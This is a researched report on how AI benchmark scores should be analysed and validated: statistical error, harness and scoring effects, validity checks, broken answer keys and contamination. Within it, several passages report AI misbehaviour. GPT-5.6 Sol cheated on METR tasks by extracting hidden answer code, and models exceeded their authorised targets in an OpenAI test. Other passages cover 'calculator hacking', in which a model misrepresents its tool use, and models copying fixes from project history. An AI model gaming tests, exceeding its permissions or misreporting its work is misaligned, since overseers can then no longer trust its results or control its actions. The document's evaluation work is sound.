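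Leaderboards compare many models at once, which raises the chance of finding a false difference. Comparing every pair among six models takes 15 tests. If all six were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false "significant" difference at the usual 5 percent level would be 54 percent. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) analysed six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about their ranking need both paired tests and a correction for the number of comparisons.

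### Clustered items and repeated runs

The formula assumes that items are independent, but items often come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to get several of its questions wrong. When Miller took this into account for one set of results, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Because precision grows with the square root of the number of items, the 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones.

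The same applies to safety tests. The 6,901 rubric criteria in *DistressBench* belong to 718 conversations, so the conversation is the natural unit for calculating the error. Paraphrases of a question aren't independent items either, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) keeps them together when it estimates uncertainty.

A chatbot can also give different answers to the same question. According to *evalci* (2026), two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Running each item several times and averaging the results reduces this noise, but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of items. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the items. Compared with one answer per item, two answers cut the variance of the score by a third, four cut it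 by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. A tester who counted ten answers to each of 200 items as 2,000 independent items would report far too narrow an interval.

Repetition is most useful when combined with pairing. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of the problems, a difference in scores has to reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison, 8 points in a paired one, and 2 to 4 points in a paired one that also averages over repeated answers. Miller advises against removing the noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, because this changes the behaviour under study.

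In safety testing, variation between runs is itself a finding, because it can show that a model sometimes gives harmful replies. If a message draws a harmful reply one time in 20, a single run will probably miss it. Twenty runs have a 64 percent chance of catching it at least once.

Adding more items and runs doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) included these sources of error in tests on safety and political ideology and found that the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than the corrected ones. With data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers, the usual 95 percent intervals became less likely to contain the true value as the sample grew, because they narrowed without allowing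 for the choice of judge and prompt. Messing's corrected intervals still contained it 95 percent of the time.

### Rare failures

A chatbot can pass every trial in a test and still have a worrying failure rate. If it fails 1 percent of the time, its chance of passing 300 independent trials is 0.99 to the power of 300, or 4.9 percent. So 300 trials without a failure rule out rates of 1 percent or more at the usual 95 percent confidence level, but not rates just below 1 percent.

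If an event never occurs in n trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its rate at about 3/n. The limit is the rate p at which the chance of seeing no events is 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

At a million uses a day, a 1 percent failure rate means 10,000 failures a day. To show that there are probably no more than ten failures a day, testers would need about 300,000 independent trials with no failures. A judge that wrongly flags 5 percent of safe replies would raise about 15,000 false alarms in those trials, and someone would have to check them.

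The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Running 30 scenarios ten times each gives 300 trials, but if the chatbot behaves almost the same way each time a scenario is repeated, they provide little more information than 30 trials would, and the upper limit is closer to 10 percent.

A reported rate of zero means little without the number of trials. In one OpenAI test, models faced difficult or impossible tasks, and the testers recorded whether they went beyond the target they were authorised to act on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48 percent of cases, and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 0 percent. Even a small test would be good evidence of an improvement that large. But zero cases in 30 trials would be consistent with a true rate as high as about 10 percent, and zero in 3,000 with one as high as about 0.1 percent. Those are very different risks in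 a model that people leave to work unattended.

### What averages and pass marks hide

An average over categories can hide a serious weakness in one of them. In *SAFE-Teen*, the overall failure rate hid such a weakness in handling indirect signs of suicide risk. Pass/fail scoring can also hide differences in severity within a category, because a curt reply and a reply with instructions for suicide each count as one failure. On a 200-item test, a chatbot with ten minor failures would score 95.0 percent, while one with eight minor failures and one severe failure would score 95.5 percent.

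Weights can correct this, but somebody has to choose them, because how much worse a severe failure is than a minor one can't be determined by statistics. In this example, the second chatbot still scores better if a severe failure counts for less than two minor ones, but worse if it counts for more. It is safer to report the number of severe failures separately, with an interval, or to pass a reply only if it meets every critical criterion. Severe failures are usually few, though, so their intervals will be wide.

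### The same model under different rules

Changing the harness can change a score by more than any of the intervals above. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 for one model under two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed.

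| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score was 62.7 percent under the Standard harness and 99.9 percent under the other. The difference between the harnesses was 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent under the Standard harness, 55 points below Astra's best score there. The harness therefore made less difference than the new model at maximum effort, and more at low effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 and so mixed the effect of the harness with that of the model.

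OpenAI had already found the effect in Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its finding.

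ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, but the Provider Adapter is better evidence of what a customer gets from a finished product. With either harness, the score depends on whether a player finishes and on how many moves it needs relative to a human baseline, so the percentages are easy to misread. People can solve every game, yet OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

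In tests with simulated users, the simulator is part of the harness too. Caban cites a study of customer-service tasks in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer.

Scoring rules can matter just as much. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same type of harness (METR, 2026). METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

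METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could do if it had to work honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR without data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

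METR considers none of the three figures robust. It believed Sol was not far beyond existing models, based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, so whether Sol ranks below or above it depends on how cheating is treated. Also, only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to the news site The Decoder.

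Changing the tasks also changes the results. When METR (2026) revised its task collection in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, although the models were the same.

### Publishing results item by item

The two pass rates in the 200-item example are enough to calculate the interval of 8.8 points, but calculating the one of 4.3 requires knowing which items each model passed. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that researchers should publish each item, the test conditions, the model's response and its score alongside the average. Others could then look for faulty items, check whether the items measure the same construct, and apply a different scoring rule to the same responses. To show that this is feasible, the paper presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million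 responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

The main objections are the extra work and the risk that published items will end up in training data. According to the paper, both are manageable compared with the harm from decisions based on poorly validated scores. Its demand applies only where release is legally and ethically feasible. If a test has to stay secret, its builders could publish item numbers, groupings and scores without the text. Outsiders could then calculate paired and clustered intervals, but they couldn't tell whether an answer key was wrong.

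## How to test whether a benchmark measures what it claims

A score with a narrow confidence interval is precise, but it can still measure the wrong construct. To check, researchers compare the benchmark with something outside it, such as experts' account of the construct, other benchmarks, or the system's behaviour in real use. Psychologists and educational testers, who developed these checks long before AI benchmarks existed, distinguish several kinds of validity. The table applies six of them to the self-harm benchmark of 360 conversations.

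| Validity | Question | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover the construct? | Crisis clinicians list the situations that matter and find them all in the benchmark | No user in the benchmark ever declines help |
| Criterion | Does the score agree with an outside standard? | Clinicians who read real conversations rank the chatbots in the same order | They rank them in a different order |
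| Predictive | Does the score forecast a later outcome? | Chatbots with low scores fail more often after release | Failure rates after release bear no relation to the scores |
| Ecological | Do the tasks and setting resemble real use? | Real and simulated users get similar replies | Simulated users write in ways that real ones don't |
| Convergent | Does the score agree with other measures of the same construct? | Another team's self-harm benchmark ranks the chatbots similarly | The two rankings are unrelated |
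| Discriminant | Does the score differ from measures of other constructs? | The ranking differs from the ranking on a mathematics test | The two rankings are nearly identical |

Predictive validity is a form of criterion validity in which the outcome comes after the test. A benchmark can do well on one type of validity and badly on another. For example, it might cover every relevant situation but use a rubric that rewards the wrong replies.

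### Content and ecological validity

Whether a benchmark has content validity depends on the claim. The health-tracking benchmarks consist almost entirely of data analysis. That is a serious gap if the claim is that a model can help people track their health, but not if the claim is only that it can analyse health data. Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to what the test is meant to measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a guide to experiments in which some people get access to AI and others don't, gives the example of AI raising scores through fluent or wordy writing.

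Researchers can check a benchmark's ecological validity by running its tasks with real people. The customer-service study that Caban cites did this with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made the agents look worse than real users did on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. These errors were consistently worse for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English.

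Researchers can also check whether a model can tell a test from ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 whether each of a set of transcripts came from a test or from ordinary use. For every type of conventional test, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts as tests, compared with only 5.4 percent of real ChatGPT conversations. The main giveaways seemed to be obvious features such as exam-style questions. A model that can recognise a test when asked won't necessarily behave differently in it, but the result shows that these tests don't look much like ordinary use.

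### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Scores on two benchmarks may correlate because the benchmarks measure the same construct, or because they share a format that some models handle better than others. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to separate these explanations. Researchers measure at least two constructs, each with at least two methods, and put all the correlations in one table.

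Suppose researchers test several dozen chatbots on two constructs, refusing harmful requests and avoiding bias. They test each construct once with multiple-choice questions and once with free answers that a model grades. The invented numbers below are correlations between the tests across the chatbots, where 1 means two tests agree perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are exactly opposed. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which are each test's correlation with a repeat of itself.

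| | Refusal, multiple choice | Bias, multiple choice | Refusal, free answer | Bias, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusal, multiple choice** | (0.90) | | | |
| **Bias, multiple choice** | 0.30 | (0.88) | | |
| **Refusal, free answer** | 0.65 | 0.15 | (0.85) | |
| **Bias, free answer** | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.35 | (0.82) |

The two refusal tests correlate at 0.65 and the two bias tests at 0.60 despite their different formats, which is convergent evidence. Tests of different constructs in the same format correlate at only 0.30 and 0.35, which is discriminant evidence. These are still higher than the correlations of 0.15 and 0.10 between tests that share neither construct nor format, so the format has some effect on the scores.

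If the 0.65 and 0.60 were swapped with the 0.30 and 0.35, a multiple-choice test of refusal would agree more with a multiple-choice test of bias than with another test of refusal. Its name would then be a poor guide to what it measured.

### Safety scores that follow general capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used a simpler discriminant test to check whether safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general capability. They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including GSM8K, and rescaled the scores so that each benchmark had the same mean and spread. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation in the scores, and they used it as each model's capability score.

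They then calculated the Spearman correlation between that score and each safety benchmark. A Spearman correlation compares rankings, so it ignores the size of the gaps between models. They scored every safety benchmark so that a higher number meant safer behaviour.

| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
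| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, so ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench correlated with general capability at least as strongly as a typical capability benchmark did. The more capable models did worse on sycophancy.

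The choice of metric alone can decide the result. Calibration, for example, is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. On one set of questions, a measure of calibration error had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy, while the Brier score, another common calibration measure, had a correlation of 0.96 because it also rewards accuracy.

Ren and colleagues worry about "safetywashing", in which developers present a general improvement in capability as progress on safety. A benchmark whose scores correlate strongly with capability may still measure safety, since some kinds of safety may improve with capability. Ren and colleagues write that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents by chance. A correlated score is poor evidence that a safety technique added anything, but it might still help a buyer choose the less accident-prone model. A low correlation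 doesn't make a benchmark good either, since random scores wouldn't correlate with capability.

### Testing whether two benchmarks share one trait

Correlations between rankings ignore which items each model passed. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, uses that information. In its one-parameter form, the chance that a model gets an item right depends only on the model's ability and the item's difficulty:

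P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model's ability and an item's difficulty are on the same scale. If they are equal, the model has a 50 percent chance of passing the item. The chance is 73 percent if the ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88 percent if it is two units above, and 27 percent if it is one unit below. Researchers observe only passes and failures, so they look for the abilities and difficulties that make those results most probable. "Ability" here means whatever trait helps a model pass the items, which on a refusal benchmark might be caution.

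To test whether two benchmarks measure the same trait, researchers pool their items and hide some of the results, for instance 20 percent. They fit the formula to the rest twice, first with one ability per model for both benchmarks, then with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then check which version better predicts the hidden results. The version with two abilities has more numbers to adjust, but that doesn't automatically help it predict the hidden results.

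Suppose a chatbot refuses nearly everything. Its ability is 2 on a benchmark of harmful requests, where it should refuse, and −1 on a benchmark of harmless requests, where it should answer. For items of difficulty 0, the two-ability version predicts that it will pass 88 percent of the first benchmark and 27 percent of the second. A single ability of 0.5, halfway between the two, would predict 62 percent for both, which is far too low for the first and far too high for the second.

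The usual measure of how well the formula predicts results is the AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen pass a higher probability of passing than a randomly chosen failure. If using a separate ability for each benchmark barely raises the AUC, one ability describes both benchmarks about as well as two.

### A comparison of 56 benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied these ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped each benchmark by the concept its makers said it measured. Seventeen benchmarks covered four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 covered seven safety concepts, such as refusal and bias. The researchers then compared pairs of benchmarks that shared a concept with pairs that didn't. They couldn't build a complete matrix like Campbell and Fiske's because the benchmarks weren't designed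 to vary concept and format systematically.

The study dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely outscored the median model, and four on which scores depended on following the answer format. In one of the latter, the instructions required one-word answers, but 52 of the 1,000 items needed two words, and 47 of the models failed all 52. That left 48 benchmarks, 37 of which had the pass-or-fail results needed for the item response analysis.

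Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. On average, the correlation within a concept was 0.29 lower for safety than for capability. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. The item-level results showed the same pattern, with separate abilities raising the AUC by 0.032 within safety concepts and 0.012 within capability concepts.

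A safety concept may have many dimensions, and what counts as safe can depend on the task, the user and the setting, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. They compare such a concept to the Apgar score for newborns, which combines five signs that need not correlate. On that view, two sound benchmarks would disagree about a model that treated men and women equally in hiring decisions but wrote racist stories. A good score on one of them therefore can't support the claim that the model is unbiased in general.

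**Reasoning and knowledge.** Apart from summarisation, benchmarks for different capabilities correlated as strongly as benchmarks for the same capability. Modelling the abilities separately raised the AUC by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, less than the 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. These scores are therefore weak evidence that one model reasons better than another but knows less.

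A correlation between models' reasoning and knowledge scores doesn't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing. Children's height and vocabulary both increase with age, so they correlate strongly in a group of children of different ages. General ability could similarly raise both scores across models. Desai and colleagues did not control for it, but they suggest doing so in future work.

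Some benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others test whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. Models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42. Modeling the two as separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.062, more than for any other pair of concepts. Part of that gain may come from the method, because the one-ability formula can't represent an inverse relationship unless researchers first reverse one set of scores. A general readiness to refuse would help a model on one kind of benchmark and hurt it on the other, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because the correlation is far from −1.

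The researchers also used a regression to predict the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they share a concept and whether they share a score format. The formats were multiple choice, short answers scored by exact match, and free answers scored by a model. Format was the better predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 compared with 0.138 for concept. When the researchers grouped formats only by whether a model did the scoring, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and concept no longer helped predict the correlation.

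The second result is hard to interpret because, among the 48 benchmarks, only tests of refusal and over-refusal used a model judge, so the effect of the judge overlaps with the effect of the subject. One refusal test separates the two because it uses multiple-choice questions. Its rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice tests more than those of the other refusal tests. Similarly, a bias benchmark's scores for gender bias agreed much more with its own scores for racial bias than with another benchmark's scores for gender bias.

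Most of these findings don't depend on one generation of models. Desai and colleagues summarized them in nine statistics and recalculated each separately for models released before October 2024 and for those released later. Eight held in both groups, while the ninth kept its direction but was no longer statistically clear in the smaller samples. All nine also held when they rescored four benchmarks with a different judge.

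### BBQ, a bias benchmark that follows reasoning

BBQ is a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Desai and colleagues suspected from an earlier analysis that its accuracy score measures reasoning. They averaged its absolute correlations with the reasoning benchmarks and subtracted the same average for the other bias benchmarks. The result, which they call a relabelling statistic, was 0.15, with a 95 percent interval from 0.07 to 0.23. A positive value means that BBQ accuracy has more in common with reasoning than with bias. By contrast, a benchmark of over-refusal scored between −0.62 and −0.52 against three capability concepts, so its label fits.

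In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The options are John, Maria and "not answerable", and the last is correct because the passage doesn't include this information. A model that relies on the stereotype that men are stronger would choose John, but a model that reasons badly might too. The accuracy score counts both as the same error, so better reading comprehension can raise a model's score without making the model less prejudiced in cases where a stereotype could still affect its answer.

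That explanation may be incomplete. BBQ also has questions in which the passage settles the answer, for instance by saying that Maria can lift twice as much as John. Ren and colleagues analysed the two kinds separately and found that general capability had a correlation of 0.77 with scores on the settled questions and −0.37 with scores on the ambiguous ones. Desai and colleagues averaged accuracy over both kinds. If the same pattern holds for their models, most of the link with reasoning comes from the settled questions, rather than from ambiguous ones like the gym question.

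The relabelling test is also fairly easy for a bias benchmark to pass, because bias benchmarks agree so little with each other. The test gives good evidence that BBQ accuracy is not a general measure of bias, and weaker evidence that it measures only reasoning. BBQ has a separate bias score, but people report the accuracy score more often.

Scores on DecodingTrust-Fair, another benchmark labelled as measuring bias, were associated with knowledge instead (0.14, interval 0.05 to 0.24). Models must predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from details such as age, education, race and sex, and they are penalised when results differ between groups. A model with more knowledge of real inequalities may therefore get a worse score. Whether that is appropriate depends on what the benchmark's makers mean by fairness.

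### Predicting what happens after release

Few studies compare benchmark scores with what happens once people use a system, and none of those below tests whether a better score means fewer people are harmed. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examined 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, and found that systems with strong scores were often not reliably useful. These cases may not be typical, so they don't show how often this happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that benchmark performance alone doesn't reliably predict real-world behaviour.

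*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes measuring predictive validity directly, as the correlation between systems' rankings on a benchmark and their rankings outside it. The easiest version is to split one benchmark at random and check whether the ranking on one part holds on the rest. A benchmark that fails this test has a serious problem, but passing is only weak evidence of predictive validity, because both parts have the same authors, format and gaps in coverage.

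A harder test is to compare a model's benchmark scores with how well people do when they use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study, had participants use chatbots to work through medical scenarios, then gave the same models licensing-exam questions on matching topics. The models' exam scores were higher than the participants' scores in 26 of 30 comparisons, as expected, but the two sets of results were largely uncorrelated, so a good exam score gave little indication of how well people would do with the model's help. Simulated users didn't solve the problem, because their results were only weakly correlated with those of real people.

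In the most detailed comparison with real use, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about the use of tools. After the new model's release, the researchers graded its real conversations in the same way and compared the rates of misbehaviour.

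They also checked OpenAI's standard test prompts, which come from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the standard prompts correctly indicated whether it would rise or fall 54 percent of the time, about as good as a coin toss. Replaying ordinary conversations predicted the direction correctly 92 percent of the time for the same categories. The comparison is small because the standard prompts cover only nine categories, and OpenAI selected those prompts to be difficult rather than representative. They may still be useful for finding ways a model can fail.

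The replay method has limits too. Its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed substantially. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. The same grader produced both the forecasts and the outcomes, so any misbehaviour that it tends to miss would be missing from both. Outsiders can't repeat the study because the conversations are private.

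In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the others, probably because WildChat contains few such conversations.

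Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from several companies, and compared this ranking with one from Petri, an automated audit that uses invented scenarios to look for serious misbehaviour such as deception. For the 11 models in both rankings, the correlation was 0.97. WildChat consists largely of short, ordinary conversations, whereas Petri targets rare and serious failures, so this is weaker convergent evidence than such a high correlation would normally be. They suggest that both rankings may mostly reflect how well models handle everyday problems, such as when to refuse or admit uncertainty. If so, the agreement is little help in predicting how often any of the models would deceive someone when the stakes are high.

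## Faulty answer keys, leaked questions and scores at the ceiling

A benchmark that does well on these checks at release can still mislead people later. Its answer key may turn out to contain mistakes, developers may train models on its questions, and models may exploit the scoring program. In the end the best models may all score about the same.

### Keys that reject right answers and keys that accept wrong ones

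Suppose model A can solve 80 percent of a benchmark's tasks and model B 60 percent, and easy and hard tasks are equally likely to have faulty keys. If a fifth of the keys reject every right answer, the models score 64 and 48 percent, and a perfect model scores only 80. If a fifth of the keys accept every answer, the models score 84 and 68 percent, and a model that solves nothing scores 20. Either fault shrinks A's lead from 20 points to 16, which makes the two models harder to tell apart.

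When a multiple-choice question has a wrong key, every model that answers correctly loses a point, and any model that picks the key's wrong answer gains one. Faulty keys also matter more as models improve. A few bad keys explain few of the failures when models fail half the tasks, but they may explain most of the failures when models fail only a tenth.

### Two audits of coding tests

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write the fix itself. A program then runs hidden tests taken from the project's own fix. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to remove unfair ones.

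Many unfair tasks remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in at least 59.4 percent of the tasks, or about 82. In about 49 of these, the tests required details of the developers' own solution, and in about 26 they checked for features that the task description didn't mention.

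In one task, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Another task comes from a code change that fixed three problems, and its tests check all three even though its description covers only one.

The auditors chose the 138 tasks because o3 had trouble with them, so the 59.4 percent fault rate doesn't apply to the other 362. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4 percent of all 500. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent, and the best model had already reached 80.9. The audit is poor evidence about tests that accept wrong answers, because o3 would probably have passed those tasks every time and so kept them out of the sample.

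OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer set with longer and more realistic tasks. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken (27.4 percent of all public tasks). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken overall.

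Some tests required particular implementation details. Some task descriptions omitted requirements that the tests enforced, and others pointed to the wrong behaviour. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description specifies one space, but the hidden test requires two. These faults mainly cause tests to reject correct answers. Other tests checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass.

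### How a model can score 80.3 percent when 30 percent of the tasks are broken

The best score on the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. A score of 80.3 percent means passing 587 tasks, more than either review found to be sound. If only about 70 percent of the tasks are sound, it seems that a model with this score must have passed some broken ones.

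| | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Fewest broken tasks the model can have passed | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks whose main fault is a test that checks too little | 30 | 69 |
| Fewest other broken tasks the model can have passed | 26 | 36 |

These minimums assume that the model passed every sound task, which is unlikely, so it probably passed more broken ones. Tests that check too little can't explain all of the passes, so the model must also have passed some tasks with over-strict tests or bad descriptions.

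That is possible because models can sometimes solve unfair tasks. A model may guess the developers' choice from the surrounding code, reproduce the fix from its training data, or find it in the project's history. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro in June because some models copied solutions from that history.

The score isn't necessarily 10 points too high. A model that passes a weak test may have written an incomplete fix, but one that guesses an unstated requirement has usually solved the stated problem too. The counts are also uncertain. The engineers often found several faults in one task, so some of the 26 or 36 may also have had weak tests. The reviewers didn't examine the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag.

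### Faulty keys outside programming

Models can help people find faulty keys. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) covers a study of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Liang Yue and Eric Vance gave 5,406 of the questions to 12 models and found 69 on which all 12 chose the same answer but the key had a different one. The key was wrong in all 63 cases they could settle. But the method misses many errors. An earlier expert review had corrected 85 of the keys, and the 12 models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of those.

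Correcting keys may change models' scores without changing their order. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, Claude Opus 5.5 checked 612 answer keys. The researchers mixed in 60 questions that all 12 tested models had answered correctly, and didn't tell Claude which these were. After the full process, 125 questions remained flagged. Of the 60 flagged questions that divided the leading models, 54 were ambiguous or had a second defensible answer, and six had a wrong or outdated key. Removing all 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points and changed the ranking only by separating two tied models. Clinicians still need to check the flags, because Claude may share the other models' mistakes.

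Expert authors make such errors too. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. In an early analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2 percent of the problems and allowed for 10 percent to be safe. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third. The June revision corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the original 350, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

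### Contamination

Contamination occurs when benchmark items or answers appear in a model's training data. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. Developers can hardly avoid this with public benchmarks, because they train models on vast amounts of web text, including the open-source projects behind SWE-bench. In a milder form, developers choose training examples that closely resemble benchmark tasks, which has an effect similar to memorisation. Branford and Kraft relay a suspicion that some developers do this with SWE-bench.

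Contamination can be detected by looking for memorised text. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about each SWE-bench Verified task over 15 turns, and used another model to rate how much each reply revealed. Each of the three models reproduced some task details that it could hardly have guessed. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced parts of the description word for word, along with the fix. Such recall is strong evidence of exposure, but it doesn't show how much the exposure raised the score. A model that recalls nothing may still have benefited from exposure.

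A model's written reasoning may also contain evidence that it has seen a task's solution before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned the later software release that introduced it. Exposure to the original fix helps most where the tests are unfair, because it reveals the unstated requirement.

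Researchers can also compare a model's scores on items its developer had access to with its scores on items the developer didn't. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in the three easier tiers. Branford and Kraft object that OpenAI and the benchmark's maker kept their partnership secret until OpenAI released o3, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. They argue that such deals undermine trustworthy evaluation whatever the AI developer then does.

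Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of the 237 problems OpenAI had access to and 42 percent of the 53 it did not. The 95 percent interval for that difference runs from about −5 to +25 points, so the data are compatible with no advantage or a large one. In Tier 4, the hardest, the model solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55 percent of the rest, the opposite of the pattern expected from contamination. Epoch AI considers neither difference statistically significant.

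The main defences against contamination all have costs.

| Defence | How it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Private items | Builders withhold the questions and answers | Outsiders can't check the keys, and they have to trust everyone who has access |
| Dated items | Testers use only questions written after the model's training data ends | Questions expire as developers train newer models, so few may remain for the latest one |
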